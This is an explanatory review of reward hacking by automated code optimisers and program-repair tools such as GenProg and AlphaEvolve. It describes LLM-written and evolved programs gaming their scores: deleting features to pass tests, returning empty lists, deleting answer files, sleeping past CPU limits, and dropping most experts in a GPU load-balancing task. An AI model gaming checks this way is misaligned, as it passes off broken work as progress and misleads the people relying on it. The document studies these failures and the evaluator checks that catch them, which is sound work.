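# Reward hacking by automated code optimisers: degenerate solutions, constraint penalties and limits on edit size

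## How automated code optimisers work and how a flawed score misleads them

An automated code optimiser is software that improves a program by making changed copies, running and scoring each one, and using the best-scoring copies as starting points for further changes. Researchers have done this with random changes for decades, under the name genetic programming. Since about 2023, large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots, have increasingly written the changes instead, and the method has moved from small mathematical functions to data-centre scheduling, chip design and warehouse routing.

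The score almost entirely determines which programs the search favours. The people who start a run want something from the program, such as a delivery plan that gets every parcel to its door cheaply, but the score measures only part of what they want. When a new version of the program improves the score but serves their goal less well, the search still favours it.

### The search loop

A run needs a seed program and an evaluator. The seed can be as crude as a set of single-line functions that return constants, according to *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the white paper on Google DeepMind's optimiser of that name. The evaluator is the code, simulator or set of tests that runs a candidate program and computes its score, which the search uses to select programs. Much of the literature calls this score the fitness function. The run then repeats five steps.

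1. The system picks a parent, an existing program from its database, with better odds for programs that scored well.
2. An LLM receives the parent, its score and usually a few other good programs, and writes a modification. In classical genetic programming a random operator does this instead, by deleting a statement, say, or swapping two.
3. The evaluator runs the modified program, the child, and computes its score.
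4. The child goes into the database with its score attached.
5. The system picks the next parent from a database that now includes the child.

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) write in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* that a run usually takes hundreds to thousands of such cycles. Many systems also split the database into islands, separate populations that evolve in parallel and occasionally exchange their best programs, so that one early success does not crowd out all other approaches.

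Designers of a random operator must work out by hand which edits to allow for each problem. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) points out that an LLM has learned common patterns from human code and makes better suggestions. But replacing a random operator with an LLM changes only step 2, and the pressure towards a high score comes from the steps around it.

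### Five optimisers and what people use them for

FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, evolves one function inside a fixed program and discards any new version that exceeds its time or memory limit or produces invalid output. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, works on whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language, and can optimise several scores at once. OpenEvolve is an open-source reimplementation of AlphaEvolve. Its developer announced it in a community article on Hugging Face, *OpenEvolve* (2025). *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a Berkeley study that ran three of these tools on ten problems in computer systems, reports that OpenEvolve has no separate correctness check before a high-scoring program enters the archive.

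GEPA began as an optimiser of LLM prompts, but Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, also tried it on code. An LLM reads the logs of a run and proposes a revision, which GEPA keeps only if it scores higher than the previous version on a small batch of tasks. ShinkaEvolve, from the company Sakana AI, is designed to need few evaluations. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, report that it found a record packing of circles into a square after 150 candidates.

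By late 2026 such optimisers were commercial products. Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026, and *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) lists early users from logistics to genomics. FM Logistic improved its warehouse routing by 10.4%. The payments company Klarna went through nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks and doubled the throughput of a model-training pipeline. Oak Ridge National Laboratory uses it to tune code for the graphics processors of its Frontier supercomputer. Singh (2026), in *CodeEvolve*, adapted the open-source OpenEvolve to business software and made seven slow Java functions about fifteen times faster on average. Mathematicians use AlphaEvolve to look for new constructions, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes. In related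 work, *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) combines teams of AI agents with formal verification, which mathematically proves that a program meets its specification.

In Google's service, the customer writes the evaluator and runs it on its own machines, while Google supplies the candidate programs. The customer is therefore responsible for finding any flaws in the score.

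### What counts as reward hacking

The true objective is what the people running the search want the program to do, and the score measures only part of it. Reward hacking, a term from reinforcement learning (training systems by trial and reward), means raising the score without a matching gain in the true objective.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. They write about policies, the rules by which a trained system acts, but the definition carries over to programs. Let S be the score and V the true value. The pair is hackable if there are two programs *a* and *b* with

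S(*a*) < S(*b*) and V(*a*) > V(*b*),

so that a step from *a* to *b* looks like progress and is a loss. Their example is a robot that should clean three rooms, each worth 1, but earns reward only for the attic. Cleaning the attic alone earns 1. Cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen earns 0, although it is worth 2.

One theorem states that if all policies are allowed, including those that act at random, an imperfect reward is always hackable unless it is constant or ranks every policy as the true reward does. If the set of policies is finite, some useful imperfect rewards are safe from hacking. This is a first argument for limiting what a search may change, but a weak one, because the score in use may not be one of the safe ones. The theorem also covers only whether a misleading step exists, not whether a given search will take it.

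*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a stricter definition, under which reward hacking occurs only if the optimised system does worse than a baseline on the true reward. A program that doubles the score but only matches the seed on the true objective would not count as a hack under this definition, though it would under the broad one. The broad definition seems to suit code search better, because people adopt an evolved program for its gain over the old one.

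The broad definition covers rather different failures, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) acknowledges in its survey of the term. An invented task helps to separate them. A program plans routes for delivery vans, and the evaluator scores each plan on a test set of 200 parcels in one district. Plans with a shorter total distance score better. The seed program's routes total 900 km.

Suppose a child program leaves out the 30 parcels for outlying villages. Its routes total 610 km, and it gets the top score. This is a degenerate solution, a program that scores well because it avoids the task by skipping work or removing a limit.

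Now suppose a child program delivers everything but has that one district's street lengths hard-coded into its choices. It needs 820 km there and does worse than the seed program anywhere else. This is overfitting to a narrow workload. The program does the work it was scored on, but the evaluator used too few examples.

Finally, a child program might tamper with the evaluator by setting its running total of kilometres to zero. The score would then no longer depend on the routes, which could be good, bad or missing.

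No single check catches all of these programs. A held-out test, an evaluation not used during the search, exposes the overfitted planner by running it on a new district. If the test uses the same formula, it won't catch a planner that skips villages, because leaving parcels behind saves distance in every district. The evaluator also needs an output invariant, a condition that every valid output must meet. Here, the condition is that all 200 parcels appear on some route. An invariant gives little protection against tampering if the program can access the code that checks it, so the evaluator has to run where the program cannot alter it.

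The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. A program that stores the answers to the visible test cases and returns them is completely overfitted, and it also avoids the task. Skalse and colleagues similarly call the distinction between tampering and other reward hacking "somewhat imprecise", because a reward could in principle account for the effects of tampering.

Overfitting alone is common enough to distort reported results. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) took programs that had improved on the public tests of programming contests and rescored them on the private tests. Two of the four optimisers they compared had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 despite a better public score.

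### Why selection multiplies a rare flaw

Suppose an LLM writes a planner that skips villages once in 500 attempts. If the loop never built on earlier programs, about 0.2% of its output would skip villages, and a person reading a sample would probably never see a case. But a run of 1,000 children has about an 86% chance of producing at least one such planner, which the loop then ranks as the best program so far.

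An exploit can then spread quickly under the settings in Ishibashi and colleagues' experiments. Each of five islands holds at most five programs. With probability 0.7, the system draws the parent of a new program from the top 20% of an island by score, which is a single program on an island of five. An exploit ranked first is therefore the parent of about 70% of new programs on its island, and many of them will inherit the omission because the score doesn't penalise it. After every 50 programs, the system copies top scorers to the neighbouring islands, and in a ring of five islands, two rounds of copying are enough to reach them all. Ishibashi and colleagues warn that a single inflated score can in this way make the rest of a search meaningless.

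FunSearch spreads its best programs through periodic resets, with much the same effect. Every four hours it empties the weaker half of its islands and restarts each one from the best program of a randomly chosen surviving island. If an exploit that passes the validity check leads on *k* islands, and *k* is no more than half the total, all *k* survive and an average of *k* emptied islands restart from the exploit, which doubles the number of affected islands.

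The selection rule determines how much the size of an inflated score matters. FunSearch groups programs with identical scores and draws a group with probability proportional to exp(*s*/*T*), where *s* is the group's score and *T* is a setting called the temperature. A group that leads another by five times *T* is about 148 times as likely to be drawn. One of ShinkaEvolve's rules uses only rank, weighting the program in place *r* by *r* to the power −α. Among ten programs, the leader gets 34% of the draws at α = 1 and 65% at α = 2, however large its score. Another ShinkaEvolve rule divides a program's weight by one plus the number of its children, so a parent becomes less likely to be drawn as it is reused. But its children can inherit the exploit, and their weights aren't reduced until they have children of their own. GEPA draws parents from the programs that are best on at least one test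 instance, which preserves variety well until a program with an exploit beats all the others on every instance and becomes the only candidate.

An exploit can also spread to programs that do not descend from the program where it first appeared. AlphaEvolve and FunSearch include earlier high-scoring programs in their prompts as examples for the LLM to improve on. ShinkaEvolve also has an LLM periodically summarise what has worked and adds the resulting recommendations, which can include the exploit, to later prompts.

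An optimiser can exploit a flawed score without any intent to do so. A random operator that deletes a line has no representation of the score, but selection keeps the deletion if it raises the score. An LLM may write an exploit by oversight or because the prompt shows it how the scoring works, and the loop treats both cases the same way. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising results from across machine learning, attributes breakthroughs and exploits to the same optimisation process, so nobody can simply turn off the tendency to exploit and keep the discoveries.

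The damage can also appear late in a run. Skalse and colleagues describe reinforcement-learning runs in which true and measured reward rose together for a while, until true reward suddenly collapsed and measured reward kept climbing. Someone watching only the measured reward would have seen steady improvement.

### What a change may touch, and what happens to a broken program

An LLM can change code with a diff edit or a whole-file rewrite. A diff edit gives a passage to find and its replacement, and leaves the rest of the file unchanged. AlphaEvolve requires the passage to match exactly, and one answer may contain several find-and-replace pairs. In a whole-file rewrite, the model writes the entire file again and may change any part of it. Novikov and colleagues reserve whole-file rewrites for very short code and for cases where a small change would not be enough.

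A model can lose code more easily in a rewrite than in a diff edit. To remove a check with a diff edit, the model must quote the check and either replace or delete it, while in a rewrite it only has to leave the check out.

Neither form limits the size of a change. A diff edit can replace most of a file, and small edits can add up to a large change. One of AlphaEvolve's matrix-multiplication programs came from 15 successive mutations that together changed the optimiser, the loss function and the starting values. An edit-size limit is a separate mechanism that caps or penalises the amount of text a child program changes. A rough counterpart in reinforcement learning is the penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution over outputs has moved from another.

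The editable region is the marked part of a program that the search is meant to change. In AlphaEvolve, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, the user marks it with two comments, EVOLVE-BLOCK-START and EVOLVE-BLOCK-END. In AlphaEvolve's own example, the scoring function is in the same file but outside the marked blocks, so the boundary also protects the evaluator. The comments cannot enforce this boundary by themselves, so ShinkaEvolve compares the code outside the markers after every proposal and requests a new proposal if any of that code has changed.

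FunSearch restricts what the LLM can edit even further. In its search for cap sets (sets of vectors in which no three sum to zero), the LLM writes only a function that ranks vectors. The fixed code around it adds a vector only if the set stays valid, so a bad ranking can produce a small set but not an invalid one. Romera-Paredes and colleagues acknowledge that fixing this code may rule out some good programs, but they found that it improved results overall. Newer designs allow broader edits. Vesper, a system by Ishibashi and colleagues, lets a coding agent work on a whole repository, including the evaluation code, and relies on another agent to review each candidate for exploits.

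When a child breaks a rule, the evaluator can reject it or subtract a penalty. Either way, it has to measure the violation first. The van evaluator, for example, can't reject or penalise a plan for missing parcels unless someone has written a parcel count into it. A rejected child never becomes a parent. FunSearch and ShinkaEvolve reject incorrect programs, and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve doing the same. The drawback is that a plan with one parcel missing is discarded just like a plan with none delivered, so the search can't build on the near miss.

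A penalty lets a program that narrowly breaks a rule stay in the search. The evaluator multiplies the measured violation by a penalty weight and subtracts the result from the score. If the weight is too low, a program can still gain by breaking the rule. For example, the planner that skips 30 parcels saves 290 km. A weight of 5 km per missing parcel subtracts only 150 km, so the planner still beats the seed, but a weight of 20 km subtracts 600 km and it loses. The retailer Coolblue, one of Google's AlphaEvolve customers, uses a strict penalty of this kind for demand forecasts that are too low, so that the winning program does not leave it short of stock.

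## Program repair: patches that pass the tests by deleting code

Reward hacking appeared in automated program repair more than a decade before language models began writing the edits. A repair tool takes a program with a known bug and a test suite that the program fails because of it, then searches for a change that makes every test pass. The score is the number of tests passed. The true objective is to remove the bug without changing the program's other behaviour, and a test suite covers only part of that.

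### How GenProg searched for a repair

Forrest, Nguyen and colleagues presented an early version of GenProg, the best-known of these tools, in 2009. It used genetic programming to repair existing C programs with three kinds of random edit: deleting a statement, inserting a copy of a statement from elsewhere in the program, and swapping two statements. Swaps were up to ten times less successful than the other two, so the 2012 version instead used a "replace" edit, which deletes a statement and puts a copy of another in its place. Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues describe that version in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*.

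1. GenProg runs the tests and records which statements each one executes. A statement that only failing tests execute gets a weight of 1. If passing tests execute it too, the weight is 0.1, and a statement that no test reaches gets 0.
2. It draws a statement at random according to these weights and deletes it, inserts a copied statement before it, or replaces it, with equal odds.
3. It applies the patch and runs the failing tests plus a random sample of the passing ones. A pass on a formerly failing test counts double.
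4. High-scoring patches become parents. Pairs of parents exchange edits, and every parent and child then receives one more random edit.
5. The search stops when a patch passes the whole suite.

Two of the three edits remove the chosen statement, and the weights favour statements that only the failing test executes. Much of GenProg's search therefore consisted of testing programs without those statements.

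Le Goues and colleagues tested GenProg on 105 defects from eight open-source programs, including the PHP interpreter and the image library libtiff. Together, the programs had 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests. They reported repairs for 55 defects, at an average cost of $7.32 in rented computing time per repair.

### Empty lists, deleted answers and sleeping programs

Some of GenProg's failures were obvious from the output. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) recount three incidents from program repair in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. In the best known, MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg's repair made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order. An invariant requiring the output to contain exactly the numbers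 in the input would have caught this degenerate solution.

In another experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One of them had tampered with the evaluator by deleting the text files when it ran. With those files missing, the test function gave full marks to that program and all the others.

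The third incident involved a limit on processor time, which the researchers had added to stop runaway programs. GenProg produced programs that slept forever. A sleeping program uses no processor time, so it never reached the limit.

Lehman and colleagues report that changing the score or banning the behaviour eventually led to properly repaired programs in all three cases. But they chose their anecdotes from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the collection can't show how often a repair tool goes wrong or how often a better score corrects the problem.

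### What the reported patches did

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) counted how many of the published patches from GenProg and two related tools, RSRepair and AE, were plausible and how many were correct. They call a patch plausible if the patched program gives the right output for every input in the test suite. They applied the patches and compared the programs' outputs with the correct ones. They then worked out by hand whether each plausible patch fixed the defect, and for each one that didn't, they wrote a new test that exposed the error.

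The 55 repairs in the GenProg study were based on 414 patches. Only 110 of these were plausible, and only 5 were correct, fixing 2 of the 105 defects. Of the plausible patches, 104 had the same effect as a single edit that removes functionality, either by deleting one statement or block or by inserting one return or exit.

Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, to see how much the rest of GenProg contributed. Kali deletes a statement or block, forces a condition to be always true or always false, or inserts a return. It tries fewer than 1,700 candidates per defect in a fixed order, with no population or random edits. It usually found a patch within an hour and did at least as well as the other tools.

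| Tool | Defects attempted | Patches examined | Plausible patches | Plausible patches equal to one removal | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 414 | 110 | 104 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 120 | 44 | 37 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 22 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | – | – | all, by design | 27 | 3 |

Faults in the test scripts and the evaluator account for all 304 implausible patches, 137 for libtiff and 167 for PHP. Of libtiff's 78 test scripts, 73 checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, the usual signal for success, and never checked the image it produced. PHP's test script is itself a PHP program, and the evaluator ran it on the patched interpreter, so a patch could alter its own test result. The evaluator also read only part of the exit status, so a crash of the interpreter could count as a pass.

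The other flaw, in the choice of tests, explains most of the patches that were plausible but wrong. Typically, the failing test was the only one that exercised some feature, so a patch could pass every test by deleting that feature. One libtiff defect was a faulty check against integer overflow. The generated patches removed the check, which brought back an old security hole that let a remote attacker run code on the machine. Other patches broke ordinary functions such as decompressing files.

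Qi and colleagues then repaired the evaluator, added their new tests, and reran GenProg on every case where it had produced a wrong patch. It found 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After they added tests against those too, it found none. This outcome is much worse than the one in the anecdotes. A likely reason is that GenProg can only rearrange statements that already exist in the program. The search space of a later tool, SPR, contains correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and only 3 of those patches are also in GenProg's search space.

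Selection can't have contributed much to these patches. Most of the defects had only one failing test, so there was no intermediate score between the broken program's and a full pass to guide the search. RSRepair, which tries edits at random, reportedly found patches faster than GenProg. A weak check and many possible deletions were enough to produce degenerate solutions, even without inheritance across generations.

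These numbers have some limitations. Qi and colleagues found that 36 of the 105 "defects" were deliberate changes of functionality, not bugs. The benchmark also came from GenProg's own developers, and deletion would succeed less often if the tests covered the affected features better. Still, Qi and colleagues cite a separate study of 224 Java defects with similar results, in which only 8 of 42 plausible patches from GenProg, Kali and a third tool were undoubtedly correct.

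### Why a small patch is not a safe one

Many of these wrong patches were tiny, or could have been. Some looked complicated but had the same effect as a single deletion. Kali, which makes only one edit per patch, found a plausible patch for 27 defects, but the patch was wrong for 24 of them.

The developers' own repairs were often longer. Le Goues and colleagues report that half of them were 25 lines or shorter, so a 25-line cap would have rejected a large share of the genuine repairs while accepting any one-line deletion. The cap would have blocked a deletion only if it removed more than 25 lines and the cap counted deleted lines. Current systems that reward small edits face the same difficulty.

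However, deleting code is sometimes the correct fix. For two of the three defects that Kali repaired correctly, the developers had also simply deleted an if statement.

### Shrinking the patch and preferring the smallest

GenProg was designed from the start to reduce the size of its patches, but only after the search was over. *GenProg*, by Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, describes how the tool compares the repaired program with the original and then applies delta debugging, which drops parts of the change and reruns the tests to find out which parts are necessary, leaving a minimal patch.

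Minimisation assumes that the repair is sound apart from some surplus edits, and that the tests can show which edits are surplus. If the search deleted a statement and the tests still pass with it back in place, minimisation restores it. But if deleting a feature is what made the failing test pass, minimisation keeps only that deletion. Qi and colleagues also examined the original GenProg system, which had been evaluated on 11 defects. The patches for 9 of them were wrong, and the two correct ones were for demonstration programs of less than 30 lines.

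Mechtaev, Yi and Roychoudhury (2015), in *DirectFix*, moved the preference for small changes into the search itself. Their hypothesis was that a simple repair is less likely to disturb behaviour that was already correct. DirectFix translates the program into a logical formula and treats each expression as a circuit. In the condition x > y, for example, one wire connects x to the operator, another connects y, and a third carries the result to the rest of the program. The tests become hard clauses *h*, which any solution must satisfy, and the existing wires become soft clauses *s*. A solver then looks for the largest subset *s*′ of *s* for which

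*s*′ ∧ *h*

has a solution, so that the program passes the tests with as few wires cut as possible. If the condition should have been x ≥ y, the solver cuts the wire that leaves the old operator and connects a new operator in its place.

Mechtaev and colleagues tested DirectFix on 98 faulty versions of small C programs and repaired 59% of them. They compared it with SemFix, a similar earlier tool that ignores the size of the change. On the defects that both tools could repair, 53% of DirectFix's repairs were equivalent to the correct version, compared with 17% of SemFix's. The tools used at most 50 tests per program to find a repair, leaving a much larger set held out to check it. On the full set, 31% of DirectFix's repairs broke something, compared with 54% of SemFix's.

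That is evidence for preferring small changes, although nearly a third of the repairs still did harm. It also comes from a setting without the easiest exploit, because DirectFix rewrites expressions and can't delete statements. It could in principle get the same effect with a condition that never holds. The method was also slow, taking 3 minutes 20 seconds on average for a 135-line air-traffic program, compared with 9 seconds for SemFix. For larger programs, the researchers had to point it to the suspicious functions.

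### Measuring behaviour as well as text

Two patches of the same size can affect a program's behaviour very differently. *Qlose* (D'Antoni, Samanta and Singh) shows this with a short function that should report whether a character `c` occurs in a string up to position `k`. The loop stops one position too early. The right repair changes the loop condition from `j<k` to `j<=k`. Another repair replaces the comparison `s[j]==c` with `c=='?'`, which passes the three tests because they all search for a question mark. Each repair changes one expression, and the new expressions are equally long, so the right repair can't be identified by measuring the change in the text.

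Qlose therefore also compares how the programs run. For every test that both the original and the repaired program pass, it lines up the two executions step by step and counts the steps at which the current line or the value of a variable differs, then adds any difference in length. On one of the tests, the original function loops four times before it finds the question mark. The right repair does the same, so its distance is 0, while the bad one returns on the first pass and has a distance of 8. Qlose first finds the repairs that change the fewest expressions, then picks the one from these with the lowest sum of expression size and behavioural distance.

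D'Antoni and colleagues tested their repair method on 11 programs of 4 to 10 lines, mostly student exercises. Minimising text distance alone produced the repair they wanted in 6 cases, minimising behavioural distance alone also in 6, and minimising a combination of the two in all 11. In one exercise, students had to compute the largest difference between two numbers in a list, and the faulty program started its running minimum at 0. Minimising text distance alone produced a repair that passed the tests but left the 0 in place, so the program would still return 5 instead of 2 for the list 3, 5.

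Eleven tiny programs are weak evidence, and the researchers judged for themselves which repairs were desirable. They acknowledge that Qlose handles only tens of lines and that its distances depend on the tests. That dependence matters a great deal for the deletions that Qi and colleagues found. If only the failing test exercises a feature, deleting the feature adds nothing to the behavioural distance, because no test that the original program passes runs that feature's code. The measure also transfers poorly from repair to optimisation, where a faster algorithm is supposed to take different steps, so comparing only outputs would be better.

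### Forbidding the usual tricks

Tan, Yoshida and colleagues, in *Anti-patterns in Search-Based Program Repair*, took a more direct route and banned the edits that kept turning up in bad patches. They inspected the patches of GenProg and SPR by hand and condensed what they saw into seven prohibitions, which any search-based repair tool can adopt. The tool may not

- delete a return, an exit, an assertion or a call that reports an error;
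- delete an if statement, a switch or a loop;
- delete the only statement in a block;
- delete an assignment whose variable the following if statement uses;
- delete the update of a loop counter;
- insert an early return or jump;
- add a condition that is always true or always false.

The last rule exists largely because of SPR. Mechtaev, Yi and Roychoudhury note in *Angelix* that SPR still deleted functionality in many of its plausible repairs, often without deleting any text. In 39% of its plausible but wrong patches, SPR had inserted a condition that can never hold, which disables a branch but leaves its code in place. The most common feature of GenProg's wrong patches was a deleted if statement, found in 28% of them.

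The approach assumes that bad repairs share features that good repairs lack. In the patches Tan and colleagues inspected, the listed features appeared in almost no correct patch, with one PHP defect and one Python defect as exceptions. These exceptions matter because GenProg's only two correct repairs were also for one PHP defect and one Python defect. The correct repair for the Python defect was to delete an if statement, which the second rule forbids.

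On 86 real bugs from 12 programs, Tan and colleagues report that repair tools that used the rules deleted less functionality, pointed more accurately to the faulty line or function, and mostly finished sooner because they had fewer candidates to try. They value the rules mainly for the hints that the resulting patches give developers, not as a substitute for a better definition of correctness. *Anti patterns for Java Automated Program Repair Tools* reports a similar effect in Java. On 14 bugs, a Java version of GenProg produced 29 plausible patches with the rules and 67 without them, and the rules reduced its running time by 22.6%. Producing fewer plausible patches is an improvement only if the missing ones were wrong, and these figures don't show whether they were.

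A list like this also covers only tricks that somebody has already seen. None of the seven rules would have stopped GenProg from adding a call that puts the program to sleep.

### Repairs by language models

A language model avoids GenProg's tightest restriction because it can write new code instead of copying statements from the same program. It can therefore produce many more correct repairs, but also many more patches that pass a weak test without fixing the bug. If the tests alone decide which patch to keep, these incorrect patches can still be accepted.

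Recent work gives little reason to think that better models have solved this problem. Dharna and colleagues, whose 2026 collection is a sequel to the one by Lehman and colleagues, conclude that large pretrained models have not removed these failures and can make them worse. They mostly left out staged demonstrations, so most of their cases arose while researchers were trying to do something else. But the cases were selected, as in the earlier collection, so they can't show how often such failures occur.

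The overfitting that Pelleriti and colleagues measured in evolved contest programs does come with a rate, but it concerns optimisation rather than bug repair.

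## Load balancing: an even load reached by ignoring most of the work

GenProg often passed its tests by deleting the feature that the failing test exercised. *Let the Barbarians In*, a December 2025 Berkeley study by Cheng and colleagues, describes a similar shortcut. In a task that involved spreading work evenly over a group of graphics processors (GPUs), an LLM balanced the load by ignoring almost all of the work.

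### Ten systems tasks and three optimisers

Cheng and colleagues tested whether automated code optimisers could match the best human-designed algorithms on ten research tasks in computer systems, including scheduling database transactions and using cheap cloud machines that the provider can withdraw at any time. They ran OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve on each task with default settings, using either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro to write the code. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 180 runs, and capped every run at 100 iterations. A run typically took between one and eight hours and cost no more than $30.

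This design gives the optimisers equal budgets, so it suits comparing them, but it is less useful for measuring reward hacking. The exploits appear as short examples in a chapter of practical advice, with no count of how often they occurred. The team also had an LLM sort 420 search traces into nine types of failure, including reward hacking, but the table of these types doesn't give their frequencies.

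### The expert-balancing task

Many large language models use a mixture-of-experts design. A router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few specialised sub-networks, called experts, which sit on different GPUs (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Some experts receive many more tokens than others, so some GPUs get more work, and the rest have to wait for the busiest one. LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) describes this imbalance in current serving software.

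The usual remedy is to copy the popular experts. In the documentation of vLLM, an open-source system for running language models, an expert in the model is called a logical expert, and its copies on particular devices are called physical experts. A token that needs a popular expert can go to any of its copies.

The program being optimised receives each expert's recent load. It distributes groups of experts over the machines, decides how many copies each expert gets, and assigns the copies to GPUs. It has to repeat this whenever the load shifts, so it should also be fast.

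The Berkeley evaluator was a simulator of 168 lines that replayed changing loads from two datasets, one of chatbot conversations and one of school mathematics problems. It measured how long the program took and how even the resulting load was:

balance = average load per GPU / highest load on any GPU.

The balance is 1 when the load is perfectly even and 0.25 when one of four GPUs does everything. The score was the average of this balance and a term that rewarded a short running time.

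### Zero weight for 97% of the experts

Cheng and colleagues report that an LLM achieved high balance by assigning zero weight to 97% of the experts. They later corrected this by requiring every expert to have at least one replica, or copy.

The paper describes the episode in two sentences. It doesn't report which optimiser and model produced the program, at which iteration, what score it got, or what share of the tokens needed the ignored experts. It also doesn't define "weight", so the program may have given those experts no copies, or it may have set their loads to zero in its own calculations. The correction suggests that they had no copies, because a rule about copies wouldn't help if every expert already had one. The paper also doesn't report whether the new evaluator rejects a program that breaks the rule or only lowers its score.

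The flaw seems to be that the score measures balance only as the ratio of the average GPU load to the maximum. If the GPUs serve all the work, the average is fixed, and a program can raise the balance only by taking work off the busiest GPU, as the researchers wanted. But a program that leaves work out can lower the average and the maximum by the same factor, which doesn't change the ratio. An even spread of 3% of the work therefore gets the same balance as an even spread of all of it.

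In an invented example, four GPUs with two slots each serve eight experts with loads of 40, 20, 10, 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. A program that places all eight can pair them as 40+2, 20+4, 10+6 and 10+8, so the GPUs carry 42, 24, 16 and 18. The average is 25 and the maximum is 42, which gives a balance of 25/42, or about 0.60. No complete placement can do better, because all eight slots are filled and the expert with load 40 must share its GPU with an expert whose load is at least 2.

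A second program counts only the first expert and copies it to all four GPUs. Each GPU carries a load of 10, so the average load equals the maximum and the balance is 1.0. The other seven experts are not on any GPU, so 60% of the load is not served.

More slots would allow a real improvement. With three slots per GPU, a program could make three copies of the largest expert and two each of the second and third. A good arrangement lowers the load on the busiest GPU to 25.3 and raises the balance to 0.99, with every expert in place. But the search would have to find the right copies and arrangement, while the exploit needs only one expert and gets a higher score.

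### Which checks catch the omission

An evaluator could apply many plausible checks to the two eight-slot placements. In the table, the second program fills each GPU's spare slot with another copy of the first expert, so the load per GPU stays at 10.

| Check | Honest placement | First expert only |
|---|---|---|
| The program runs and fills every slot | passes | passes |
| Every GPU has work | passes | passes |
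| The GPU loads add up to the load of the placed experts | passes (100 = 100) | passes (40 = 40) |
| The balance stays high on a new set of loads | about 0.60 or whatever the loads allow | 1.0 again |
| The GPU loads add up to all the load in the test data | passes (100 = 100) | fails (40 instead of 100) |
| Every expert has at least one copy | passes | fails (seven missing) |

Only the last two checks are coverage invariants, which compare the program's output with the work it received. The third looks similar but compares the output with itself. The fourth is a held-out test that uses the same formula, so it misses the same failures.

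The two coverage invariants catch different errors. An expert that receives no tokens in the test data adds nothing to the total load, so a program could drop it and still pass the load check, even though the next user's question might need that expert. The rule of one copy per expert would catch the omission, but it would not catch a program that places all eight experts and overwrites seven of the loads with zero. If the evaluator computes the balance from the program's figures, that program gets a false score. The evaluator should therefore count the copies and also recompute the GPU loads from its own record of the demand.

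### Why adding signals is not enough

Cheng and colleagues advise combining several signals in the evaluator, such as correctness, efficiency and robustness, and adding adversarial tests. They also recommend restricting what the model may edit, mainly because of exploits on two other tasks.

Adding a signal to the score protects against this exploit only if skipping work worsens that signal enough to cancel the gains in the others. The expert-balancing score already combined two signals, balance and speed, and a program could improve both by leaving experts out, because it then had fewer to place.

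Even a sensible-looking coverage term can still reward dropping an expert. Suppose the evaluator multiplies the balance by the share of the load that has a server. In the eight-slot example, the score of the program that keeps only the first expert drops from 1.0 to 0.40, below the honest placement's 0.595. But a program that leaves out only the smallest expert has GPU loads of 40, 24, 16 and 18. Its balance is 24.5/40, or 0.6125, and multiplying by 0.98 gives 0.600. That is slightly higher than the honest score, even though every request that needed the missing expert would fail.

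A strict invariant removes that incentive. It can still be combined with the study's recommendation to give invalid programs a reduced score instead of zero, as long as no incomplete placement can outrank a complete one. For example, the evaluator could score complete placements by their balance and incomplete ones by their coverage minus 1. The placement without the smallest expert would get −0.02 and the one with only the first expert −0.60, while every complete placement would score above zero. The search could then use a nearly valid program as a parent without ever choosing it as the winner.

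### The legitimate result

The same task also produced one of the study's best results. The search started from an open-source program by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. That program goes through the experts in order of load and puts each on the least loaded GPU with a free slot, and it reached a balance of 0.66 in 693 milliseconds. An unpublished program from a leading AI laboratory reached the same balance in 19.5 milliseconds. The best evolved program did so in 1.51 milliseconds, 13 times faster than the laboratory's version.

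The program is fast because it places experts in a zigzag pattern. It sorts the experts by load, deals one to each GPU from left to right, then deals the next row from right to left. In the example, the GPUs first receive loads of 40, 20, 10 and 10, and then 2, 4, 6 and 8, which is the same as the honest placement above. A formula gives each expert's position, so the program can compute all positions at once instead of looping through the GPUs.

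This step can't lose an expert, because every item on the sorted list gets a GPU. The risk is in the earlier step, which decides how many copies each expert gets. Cheng and colleagues describe that step as the most unstable part of the search, with attempts switching between copying the least-used experts, overloading the popular ones and spreading copies in proportion to load. Few of these attempts raised the score, and the final program simply copies the overloaded experts. The exploit may well have come from one of these attempts, though the paper doesn't connect the two.

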